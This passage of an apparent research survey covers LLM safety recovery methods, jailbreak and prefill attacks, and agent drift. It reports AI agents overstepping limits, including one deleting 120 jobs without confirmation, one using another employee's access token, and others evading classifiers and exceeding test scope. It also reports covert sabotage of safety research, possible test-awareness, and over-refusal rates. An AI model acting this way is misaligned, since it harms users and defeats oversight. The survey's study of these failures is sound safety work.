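Self-ReSET can also learn only from errors that the guard detects. Of the beginnings the guard flagged, 94.2% were unsafe according to GPT-4o, but it missed about a third of the unsafe ones. This may partly explain why most H-CoT attacks, which hide a harmful request in reasoning that looks innocent, still succeeded. With Self-ReSET, the Qwen model gave safe answers in 23.5% of cases and the Llama model in 37%, far more than the 3% and 1% with DAPO.

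### Discarding the unsafe text

The methods so far leave the harmful beginning in the response. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) instead trains a model to produce a reset token when its partial response is unsafe, and then to write a new response. The software removes everything up to and including the reset token before it returns the result. While writing the new response, the model can still use the unsafe text as context, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

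The model can reset only once per response. This keeps the method compatible with ordinary fine-tuning and RLHF, and one reset seems enough because the second attempts were almost always safe.

A full reset discards a long answer even if only one sentence is bad. Later methods remove just part of the response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs one special token for the type of violation and another for how far back to delete.

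Teaching such corrections can make a model worse at other tasks. The same paper tested an earlier partial-deletion method, BSAFE, whose training data are questions and answers that one model wrote and another labeled for safety violations. A model trained on this data scored 28.2% on a set of chat requests, significantly below an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The likely cause is the quality of the generated data, so backtracking in general may not have this problem.

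Deletion protects people only when the developer controls the software. Someone running an open-weight model can read the deleted text or block the reset token. A chat service that displays each word as the model writes it would also show the harmful part before deleting it.

Deletion could also weaken the incentive to start safely. If the reward depends only on the final text, a harmful first attempt doesn't lower the reward as long as the model deletes it. As in the two-token example, the model that scores highest under such a reward could still start harmful answers fairly often. A small penalty for each reset would restore some of the incentive, but it would also make the model less likely to reset when it should.

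### Safety verdicts in the pretraining text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, begin much earlier, in pretraining. They split ordinary documents into segments of up to about 100 words and label each one with a small classifier. After each segment they insert a short verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. The text ends after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. They then fine-tune the model on responses in the same format and on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues.

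One paper argues that removing harmful documents from the pretraining data isn't enough, because a model can work out harmful information from harmless facts. It demonstrates this with an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which learning that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, but telling someone which drug to use to cause it counts as harmful. A model that had never seen harmful statements still gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests under a prefill attack. When safety verdicts were added to the same data, the rate fell to 7.6%, and accuracy on harmless questions rose slightly, from 73.5% to 75.0%.

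They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real text. The model trained with verdicts resisted prefills and GCG better than a standard model or one pretrained on filtered and rewritten data. A model trained with verdicts only after pretraining recognized 80.4% of unsafe responses, compared with 91.2% for the model trained with them throughout, and harmful fine-tuning removed its checking behavior more quickly. However, the ability of models trained with verdicts only after pretraining to recognize unsafe text improved rapidly with size, so large models may gain less from the more expensive approach of including verdicts throughout.

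The prefill test used only the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, about five tokens, so it provides little evidence about recovery deep in a response, though regular verdicts seem well suited to such recovery.

Resistance to fine-tuning also depended on measures taken by the company that hosts the model. In the main test, the company mixed about 30 of its own examples into a customer's data and made the model begin its response with a verdict. With both measures in place, harmful fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to only 7%. Without them, the rate rose to 79.5%, so the method offers little protection once someone can download and retrain the model.

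### Harmful text that remains

A late refusal can't take back what the model has already written. This hardly matters in a prefill attack, because the attacker supplied the harmful beginning. But if the model starts writing harmful content by itself, 100 tokens may be enough to reveal the dangerous part. A model that checks itself every 100 words can write up to 100 harmful words before it stops.

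The same problem affects reasoning models. Self-ReSET's reward and safety scores depend on the final answer, so a response can count as safe even if the reasoning contains detailed instructions. Struppek and colleagues counted such cases as successful attacks. Cutting the stored text at the first unsafe token should encourage the model to recover early, but the reward doesn't require it.

Stopping can occasionally be worse than continuing because, as Young points out, a complete response might add context that makes it less harmful. For example, a model that has explained how to mix two cleaning products might do more good by adding that the fumes are toxic than by stopping with an apology. Most recovery examples teach only refusal, so they don't train a model to correct what it wrote.

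### Harmless answers cut short

A model that can refuse at any point also has more chances to refuse by mistake. If a safety check independently flags 1% of harmless segments, a harmless answer with ten segments has almost a 10% chance of being cut short. Pretraining with verdicts made such mistakes somewhat more common. Among the responses the model flagged as unsafe, the share that were actually safe rose from 2.3% to 5.1%.

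Self-ReSET shows that recovery training doesn't have to increase over-refusal. Half of its training prompts are harmless, and refusing them earns no reward. Two of the three models answered more XSTest prompts after training, while Qwen3-8B answered slightly fewer (96.4%, down from 98.8%). But XSTest is an easy test for Qwen3-8B, and RAPO's over-refusal looked much worse on Ri and colleagues' harder prompts.

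XSTest also measures how a model responds to a prompt from the beginning. A more relevant test would start the model partway through a harmless answer that contains alarming words, such as a history of chemical weapons or a scene from a crime novel, and measure how often it breaks off. Training could use the same kind of text. Qi and colleagues' harmless examples start from the prompt, so none directly trains the model to continue a harmless response that looks harmful.

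## Checking safety again while the response is being written

Recovery training works only if the model starts to refuse within the next few tokens, however far into the response it is. A company that runs the model itself can also check the text at intervals and stop the response if a check fails. Other methods change the model's internal activations during training, or make the model state its decision before it replies.

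### Returning to the start of the turn

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which special markers show where each turn begins. Safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse right after the marker that opens its own turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) therefore inserts that marker again partway through the response. The model then predicts its next token at a point where safety training taught it to refuse, with any harmful text it has already written in its context.

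The simpler version needs no training. The software copies the response so far about every 100 tokens, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user receives the refusal and the response ends. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the response continues.

The second version generates no text. It takes the hidden state $h$ at the marker, which is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the network, and computes

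$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The numbers $w$ and $b$ make up a linear probe, which Zhang and colleagues trained on about 33,000 responses, a third of them harmful. It classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly. Probes that read the last ordinary token instead of the marker did consistently worse.

Testing how far into a response a safety method still works requires long harmful answers, which strong models rarely write. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write them, at an average of over 3,500 tokens, and prefilled responses with up to the first 2,500 tokens of these answers. An ordinary model, or one with recovery training, passed if a refusal appeared in the next 50 tokens, while the probe passed if it flagged the text.

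Nine open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families almost stopped refusing as the prefills got longer. Two models trained on recovery examples up to 100 tokens deep still refused about 40% of the time at 500 tokens. Qi and colleagues tested prefills only up to 40 tokens, so this is better evidence that the effect of recovery training extends past the trained depths but weakens. With the probe, all nine models kept refusing nearly 100% of the time at every depth.

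The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The first column averages four benchmarks, and the second averages four kinds of jailbreak prompt.

| Method | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Recovery examples | 55.6% | 62.5% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 97.0% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
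| Separate safety model (Granite Guardian) | 98.0% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Marker, model continues | 87.2% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
| Marker, probe | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% counts only the probe's false alarms. Users would also see the model's ordinary refusals, which already occur on 14.0% of these prompts. On seven benchmarks of math, code and factual questions, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of answers. Its false-alarm rate also stayed near zero when the test started up to 600 tokens into a harmless answer, which measures mid-response mistakes more fairly than starting from the prompt.

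Granite Guardian stopped slightly more jailbreaks than the probe, and the same was true on most of the other models. But the probe raised fewer false alarms and needs less time and memory. A separate safety model has to process the whole response, which took almost 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes of memory for 10,000 tokens. The probe reuses the main model's stored computations, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes at any length. Each check takes about as much work as generating one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds roughly 4% to the work of generating the response. Letting the model write 20 extra tokens at every hundredth token can add up to 20%.

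The probe could have done well on the depth test by recognizing one kind of model's style, because the harmful answers it was trained on came from the same kind of fine-tuned GPT model as the test prefills, while the harmless ones came from elsewhere. The jailbreak results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tested models wrote the harmful text themselves in those tests.

### Harm that the model represents but doesn't act on

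The two versions differ most on models with weak safety training. On Ministral-8B, jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time without a defense. Inserting the marker and letting the model continue lowered this only to 60%, while the probe lowered it to 2%. The hidden state contained enough information to identify the text as harmful, but the model usually kept writing it even when given a new chance to refuse.

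Such a model lacks the connection between recognizing harm and refusing. This would help explain why a few hundred recovery examples can have a large effect, since they don't have to teach the model what is harmful. The model's recognition of harm won't necessarily appear in the divergence curves, because an aligned model may predict the next harmful word just as its base model does and still represent the text as harmful.

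As with the probes of reasoning models, a probe alone is weak evidence that the model uses this information. The version without a probe is stronger evidence because the model itself produces the refusal. Zhang and colleagues also traced internal features associated with refusal in Gemma-2 on one harmful prompt. The features were nearly inactive during the harmful answer and became active when the marker appeared. All the tested models had been through chat training, so these results can't show whether safety training created the signal or only linked it to the marker.

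The signal survives some retraining better than the refusals do. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Gemma's refusal rate with recovery training fell from 90% to 10% at a depth of 100 tokens. The probe still flagged over 99% after 1,000 steps. It was less reliable against jailbreak prompts. The same harmless fine-tuning raised one attack's success rate against the probe from 2% to as much as 50%, so a company would need to retest the probe whenever it updates the model.

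Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signal could also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. That would be riskier than using it as a check, because the model could learn to produce hidden states that the probe scores as safe, much as models learn to game a step scorer.

### Checking the prompt, then every token

A check that runs only once, before the model writes, misses many prefills. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check to choose between three ways of responding. If the input looks clearly harmful, the user gets a fixed refusal. If it looks harmless, a copy of the model trained on recovery examples writes the reply. If the result is uncertain, the original model and the copy both predict every token. *SafeThinker* samples from a mixture of the two predictions when they are similar, and uses the copy's most likely token when they differ sharply.

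The first check classified many prefills as harmless. On Llama-3-8B, 10-token prefills succeeded 81.5% of the time without a defense and 3.3% of the time with the full system. The rate rose to 38.0% if the original model handled the inputs classified as harmless. It was only 0.6% when the recovery-trained copy handled every input, so recovery training accounts for most of the protection against prefills. Comparing the models token by token helped more against jailbreaks than against prefills. An attack that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes succeeded 6.6% of the time against the copy alone and never against the full system.

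The system added almost no delay on math and database tasks, but the second model uses extra memory. The prefills were also at most 40 tokens long, and recovery training still works well at that length.

### Training the activations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains the model to alter the internal activations that lead to harmful output. The response then breaks down as the model starts to produce it, without the model having to refuse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes the effect as steering harmful internal states toward nonsense. Because the activations trigger the breakdown, it can in principle happen at any point in the response.

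Zou and colleagues reported that the method resisted strong attacks not used in training and reduced harmful actions by AI agents under attack. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) soon re-examined the robustness claims in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, noting that many alternatives to adversarial training had later failed rigorous tests.

Results for a related method, X-Boundary, vary a lot with the model and the attack. *ShallowDefend* tested it on harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation. With Llama-3.1-8B, 97.9% of replies were safe on requests from a standard benchmark, but only 52.0% on attacks that people had written. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 68.0% and 27.4%.

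The balance between terms in a training objective can depend on the model. X-Boundary has one term that changes the direction of activations on harmful text and another that penalizes any movement of activations on harmless text. The first is a cosine, which can't exceed 1, and the second is a distance, which grows with the size of the activations. Typical activations had a size of about 10 in Llama-3.1 and 182 in Qwen3, so a 5% movement would give a penalty of about 0.5 in Llama-3.1 and 9.1 in Qwen3. On Qwen3, the second term overwhelmed the first until the researchers rescaled it.

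Coalson and Hong start from a different weakness. They found that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its activations, and that many jailbreak prompts work by weakening it. They call this fail-open, because the model complies when one part of the mechanism fails. Their training makes the model learn several independent ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, it finds a direction on which refusals currently depend, blocks it together with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse anyway. In round $k$ the loss is

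$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta^{(k)}(r \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta^{(k)}$ is the model with $k$ directions blocked, $r$ is a refusal of the harmful request $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The second term applies only to harmless requests, where nothing is blocked.

The training did create backups, since Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests even with all ten directions blocked at once. The rate was 97% after a variant of the training that blocked only the latest direction in each round. Across five models, the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak fell from about 28% before training to 1.6% after it.

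Prefills of 5 to 25 tokens succeeded 49.6% of the time before this training and 21.7% after it. Most of the remaining successes were on Llama-3-8B, where prefills worked 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 6% on the other four models. Yet Llama-3-8B also resisted jailbreak prompts best, with a success rate of only 0.5% for those attacks. The refusals in the training data all start at the first token of the response, as in ordinary safety training. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on prefills.

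### Making the early decision explicit

*ShallowDefend* takes the opposite approach and keeps the decision at the start. Before every reply, its model writes a one-line assessment of what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, and a line with its decision, either "comply" or "refuse".

Because the decision is a fixed word, a simple rule can reward it without a judge reading the reply. The researchers build each training conversation from a request they know to be harmful or harmless, and GRPO rewards the model if its last decision matches the request's type and a reply follows. Training only the tokens up to the decision still made the replies safer, although it increased over-refusal.

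| | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Harmless XSB prompts refused | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Asking the models for the two lines without training them raised the average safety rate to only 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen3. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both trained models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, a second over-refusal test.

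In one experiment, the researchers removed the decision line and kept the assessment. Safety fell in every test, and against human-written attacks it fell below the original model's. In a second experiment, removing the assessment did less damage and mainly increased over-refusal.

The overwriting test mentioned earlier used 104 harmful conversations. When the word was set to "refuse", even the untrained model always replied safely. When it was set to "comply", the untrained model became drastically less safe, while the trained models stayed far safer. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the choice of word.

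This protection is still shallow. When the researchers supplied a decision to refuse and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply, a few prefilled tokens removed most of the untrained model's safety. Training made Llama considerably safer after short prefills, but its safety declined as the prefills grew longer, and training helped Qwen3 very little. *ShallowDefend* assumes that attackers control only the user's messages, so it doesn't claim to resist prefills.

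Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, use an even shorter early signal. They fix the first token of every response to one that usually opens the model's refusals. For Llama-2-7B-Chat this token is "I", which can also begin a helpful answer, so the model can still comply.

### Who runs the model

Whether a method protects against someone who holds the weights depends on where the safeguard sits.

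| Method | What stays in the weights | Added delay | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and probe | Nothing | About one token per check | 0.4% flagged, besides the model's own refusals |
| X-Boundary | Changed activations | None | 16.8% (Llama-3.1), 18.8% (Qwen3) |
| Fail-closed alignment | Several ways to refuse | None | 20.4% on average, up from 7.6% |
| *ShallowDefend* | The habit of deciding first, and somewhat safer replies | Two lines before each reply | 20.4% (Llama-3.1), 26.4% (Qwen3) |

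The false-alarm figures come from different models and samples, so small differences between them mean little. Coalson and Hong report that their models answer 88.5% of harmless prompts, but half of that average comes from ordinary instructions, which nearly every model answers. On XSTest alone, their models answer 79.6%, even though the training data included other prompts from the same benchmark.

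Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their check protects a model only when its operator controls the software, since anyone who runs the model on their own software can leave the check out. An operator with that control can also refuse prefills, so for a hosted model the check is probably most useful against jailbreaks and against harmful text that the model starts on its own.

Some harmful text can reach the user between checks, as with safety verdicts every 100 words, but here the operator can prevent most of this by holding back each block until it passes the check. The user would then wait slightly longer for the first words, though the rest could arrive at almost normal speed.

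## Long documents, long conversations and agent runs

The deepest test in the previous section placed 2,500 tokens of harmful text in a response. Long conversations and agent runs can go on far longer, and usually nobody forces a bad beginning. (An agent is a model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. Each of its turns ends with a tool call or a final answer.)

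Behavior can change over a long document, conversation or agent run for at least three reasons. The original instruction may lose influence as more text follows it. The model may make a mistake and then continue it, much as it continues a prefill. Or training may have included few conversations and runs this long.

Changing the history can help separate these causes. If the instruction's influence has faded, repeating it late in the run should help. If the model is continuing its own mistakes, an equally long history without mistakes should help. Lack of practice is harder to isolate because doing so requires training the model on longer runs and testing it again.

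Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes a case that fading can't explain. When a session resumed, the model received a reminder that deleting anything required the user's confirmation in the current turn. In its reasoning, the model repeated the reminder and decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" counted as confirmation. It then deleted 120 jobs.

### Loss of character in conversations

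A chat model can gradually stop behaving like the assistant its developers trained, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2024; a different Li), who found that Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in models' internal activations along which this drift happens. They analyzed how the content of 15,000 user messages from multi-turn conversations related to the model's position on this axis in its next response. Requests for well-defined tasks, technical explanations and how-to guides kept models close to the assistant persona. Models drifted when users asked them to reflect on their own workings, describe their own experiences or write creatively in a particular voice, and when users confided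 in them about emotional difficulties.

Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from topic. A hundred turns of debugging might change a model less than ten turns about whether it has feelings. Placing the same message early and late in otherwise similar conversations would show how much length adds. The axis measures the model's internal state, so a shift along it doesn't by itself show that the model behaved worse.

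Anthropic's automated audits score "character drift", the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 did better on this than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The result is an average score from a judge model, and the definition doesn't specify a number of turns, so it isn't comparable with the eight rounds for Llama-2.

Common tests of factual accuracy don't cover the later parts of a document. The suite in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) consists of single-turn questions, so a good score doesn't show whether a 20-page report becomes less accurate toward the end. One could test this by planting a false figure on page 2 and counting how often the model repeats or corrects it on page 15.

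### Goal drift in agents

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues measured it over more than 100,000 tokens by comparing each agent's behavior with a neutral baseline. The agents either faced competing goals or spent some time pursuing another goal as a means to the original one. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required long-term adaptation and the environment pushed against the goal.

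Arike and colleagues also found evidence that agents become more likely to copy patterns from their context as it grows. This suggests that drift comes at least partly from the accumulated text, not just from the growing distance to the instruction.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides stronger evidence for that view. Newer agents were told to maximize profit while running a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and they mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they received a history in which a weaker agent had drifted from the goal, they often did the same. The agents could follow the instruction, so the content of the history probably made the difference.

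Such histories can arise in practice. When Anthropic's misuse classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the company's apps pass the request to an Opus model, so the Opus model can continue from Fable 5's replies.

However, a stable goal isn't always desirable. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that a deceptive model is less dangerous if it can't keep a goal for long.

### Why recovery matters more in longer runs

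Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of going off track at each turn. Once off track, it has some fixed chance of returning at each turn. The table shows how likely it is to be off track at the end of a run.

| Chance of returning per turn | After 20 turns | After 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 31.7% |
| 0% | 9.5% | 63.3% |

After 20 turns, an agent that returns 1% of the time looks almost the same as one that never returns, so a short test could easily miss the difference. Halving the rate of mistakes would lower the 31.7% only to 18.4%, while a 50% chance of returning would lower it to 1.0%. An agent that has deleted a database can't undo the damage by behaving well afterwards.

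### Continuing a run that has already gone wrong

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures something close to this chance of returning. It gives a model the role of a research agent inside an AI company, inserts earlier reasoning and actions that begin to sabotage safety research, and records how often the model actively continues the sabotage. Anthropic published the results first in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) and later in the two system cards above.

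| Model | May card | June card | July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Mythos 5 | | 14% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | | | 0.1% |

The rate for Mythos Preview fell from 7% to 2% between May and June. From June on, AISI used new methods to make the scenarios more realistic, so only figures within one card are comparable. The rate for Opus 5 comes from 2 of 1,482 samples, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%.

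Without an inserted beginning, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 never sabotaged the research. Mythos 5's sabotage rate rose from zero to 13.6% when a run had already gone wrong, which resembles the effect of a prefill on a chat model. In the June test, Mythos 5 was also often covert. In 69% of the cases where it continued the sabotage and the inserted history included reasoning, its own reasoning didn't match its output.

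AISI says this could matter outside the test because a small misstep might grow into a larger one, a user's harmful intent might become clear only after the agent has started to help, or one misaligned copy of a model might spread its behavior by prefilling others.

The low rates are harder to interpret. All the models could distinguish the tests from real use when prompted to, and they may act on that distinction without mentioning it. As with other prefills, a model may also stop because it detects that it didn't write the earlier actions.

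The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no continuation test by AISI. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Mistakes that nobody inserted

In a related test, Anthropic researchers collected internal coding sessions in which Claude models had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or changing production databases. They cut each session just before the destructive action and let several models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment.

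Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as Mythos Preview, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects. This test begins before the model has made a mistake, so it measures whether the model makes one, not whether it stops afterwards.

In earlier versions of this experiment, models acted destructively more often when they continued their own sessions. Selection bias would produce this result, because the researchers had picked the sessions in which that model went wrong. They reduced the bias by averaging over sessions from several models. Restarting a model from its own rare errors has a similar problem, although it would otherwise be the most realistic test of recovery.

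Some runs go wrong because of actions the model itself initiates. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and took actions that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

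Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use found a much lower rate. Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The two figures come from different settings and also use different units. If 0.01% of completions contained such an attempt, independently of each other, about 2% of 200-completion runs would contain at least one.

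### What a final reward tells the third action

Training often gives an agent a single reward at the end of a run. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that this makes credit assignment harder as runs get longer.

The Mythos 5 card describes an automated audit in which the model had to submit a code change, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. The model found another employee's access token and used it, although it called this "ethically questionable" in its reasoning.

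Suppose an agent uses the token at action 3 of a 20-action run. It normally completes such tasks half the time. Using the token raises its chance of success to 80%, fixing a bug at action 12 raises it to 100%, and the run earns a reward of 1. The table also shows the credit if the developer deducts 1 for using the token, assuming agents use it too rarely to change the average reward.

| Action | Final reward only | Final reward with penalty | Turn-level credit | Turn-level credit with penalty |
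|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: uses the token | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 12: fixes the bug | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| The other 18 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With only a final reward, action 3 receives the same credit as the other 19. This credit averages +0.3 over many runs, because a fifth of the runs that use the token still fail. Turn-level credit gives action 3 +0.3 every time, so it reinforces the violation with less noise if the reward measures only task success. Turn-level credit is better for safety once there is a penalty, because the penalty then applies to the violation and not to the bug fix.

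*VETTA* (2026) assigns credit to both turns and tokens, in five steps:

1. The agent works through tasks and receives its rewards.
2. The value function, or critic, learns to make separate predictions for turns and tokens. To save computation, it keeps only the early layers of the model from which the agent started.
3. From these predictions, the method calculates an advantage for every turn and another for every token.
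4. It subtracts the average token advantage within a turn from each token's advantage, then combines the result with the advantage of the turn.
5. PPO updates the agent.

Leaving aside any weighting of the two parts, token $t$ of turn $k$ receives

$$A_{k,t} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \big(A_{k,t}^{\text{token}} - \bar{A}_k^{\text{token}}\big).$$

Suppose the bug fix has four tokens with token advantages of 0.02, 0.50, 0.02 and 0.06, which average 0.15. Its turn advantage is 0.2, so each token's advantage rises by 0.05, giving 0.07, 0.55, 0.07 and 0.11, which average 0.2. Errors in the token predictions can therefore shift credit between tokens within a turn, but they can't change the turn's average.

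The difficult part is estimating what each turn was worth. *TRACE* (2026) divides runs at tool calls, because each call changes the information the agent has. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares turns taken in similar situations across different runs. But *TreeHCA* (2026) argues that runs may contain few alternatives at the points that matter most, so it credits each turn based on the outcomes of its continuations. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) compares each turn with all the others and gives more weight to those in similar situations, though its tests mainly covered models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

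These methods redistribute a reward for the outcome, so they would credit using the token if that led to success. A judge that reads each turn could penalize that step directly. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one such method, TARL, in which a language model evaluates every turn during training. As with other process rewards, the agent might learn to exploit the judge's errors.

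### Training and testing at the intended length

Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse at the start of a turn, and an agent starts a new turn after every tool result. A 20-action run therefore has many more natural points to stop than one long answer does, which makes the 13.6% for Mythos 5 more worrying.

Agents' mistakes are often harder to recognize than dangerous text. Unlike bomb instructions, which are harmful in almost any context, a command that deletes 120 jobs is harmful only if the user hasn't approved it. A model that has learned to stop partway through overtly dangerous text may not have learned to check its permissions, so low attack success rates in refusal tests are weak evidence that it will avoid this kind of error.

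The lengths also differ greatly.

| Training | Bad beginnings in training | Longest safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Up to 100 harmful tokens | 40 tokens in the original study, at least 500 in a later one |
| Worst insertion | 50 harmful tokens | 100 tokens |
| Self-ReSET | The model's own reasoning, cut at the first unsafe token | A full unsafe chain of thought |
| Turn-level credit | None added on purpose | Mostly task success, not safety |

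Of these, only Self-ReSET was tested for safety at roughly its intended length, since it is meant for a model's reasoning before a single answer. Turn-level methods train on multi-turn tasks, but *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* observes that researchers still evaluate agents mainly by whether the whole run succeeds. To find out whether agents can learn recovery at this scale, researchers could start some training runs after a mistake, reward the turn in which the agent stops, and then test the agent on much longer runs.
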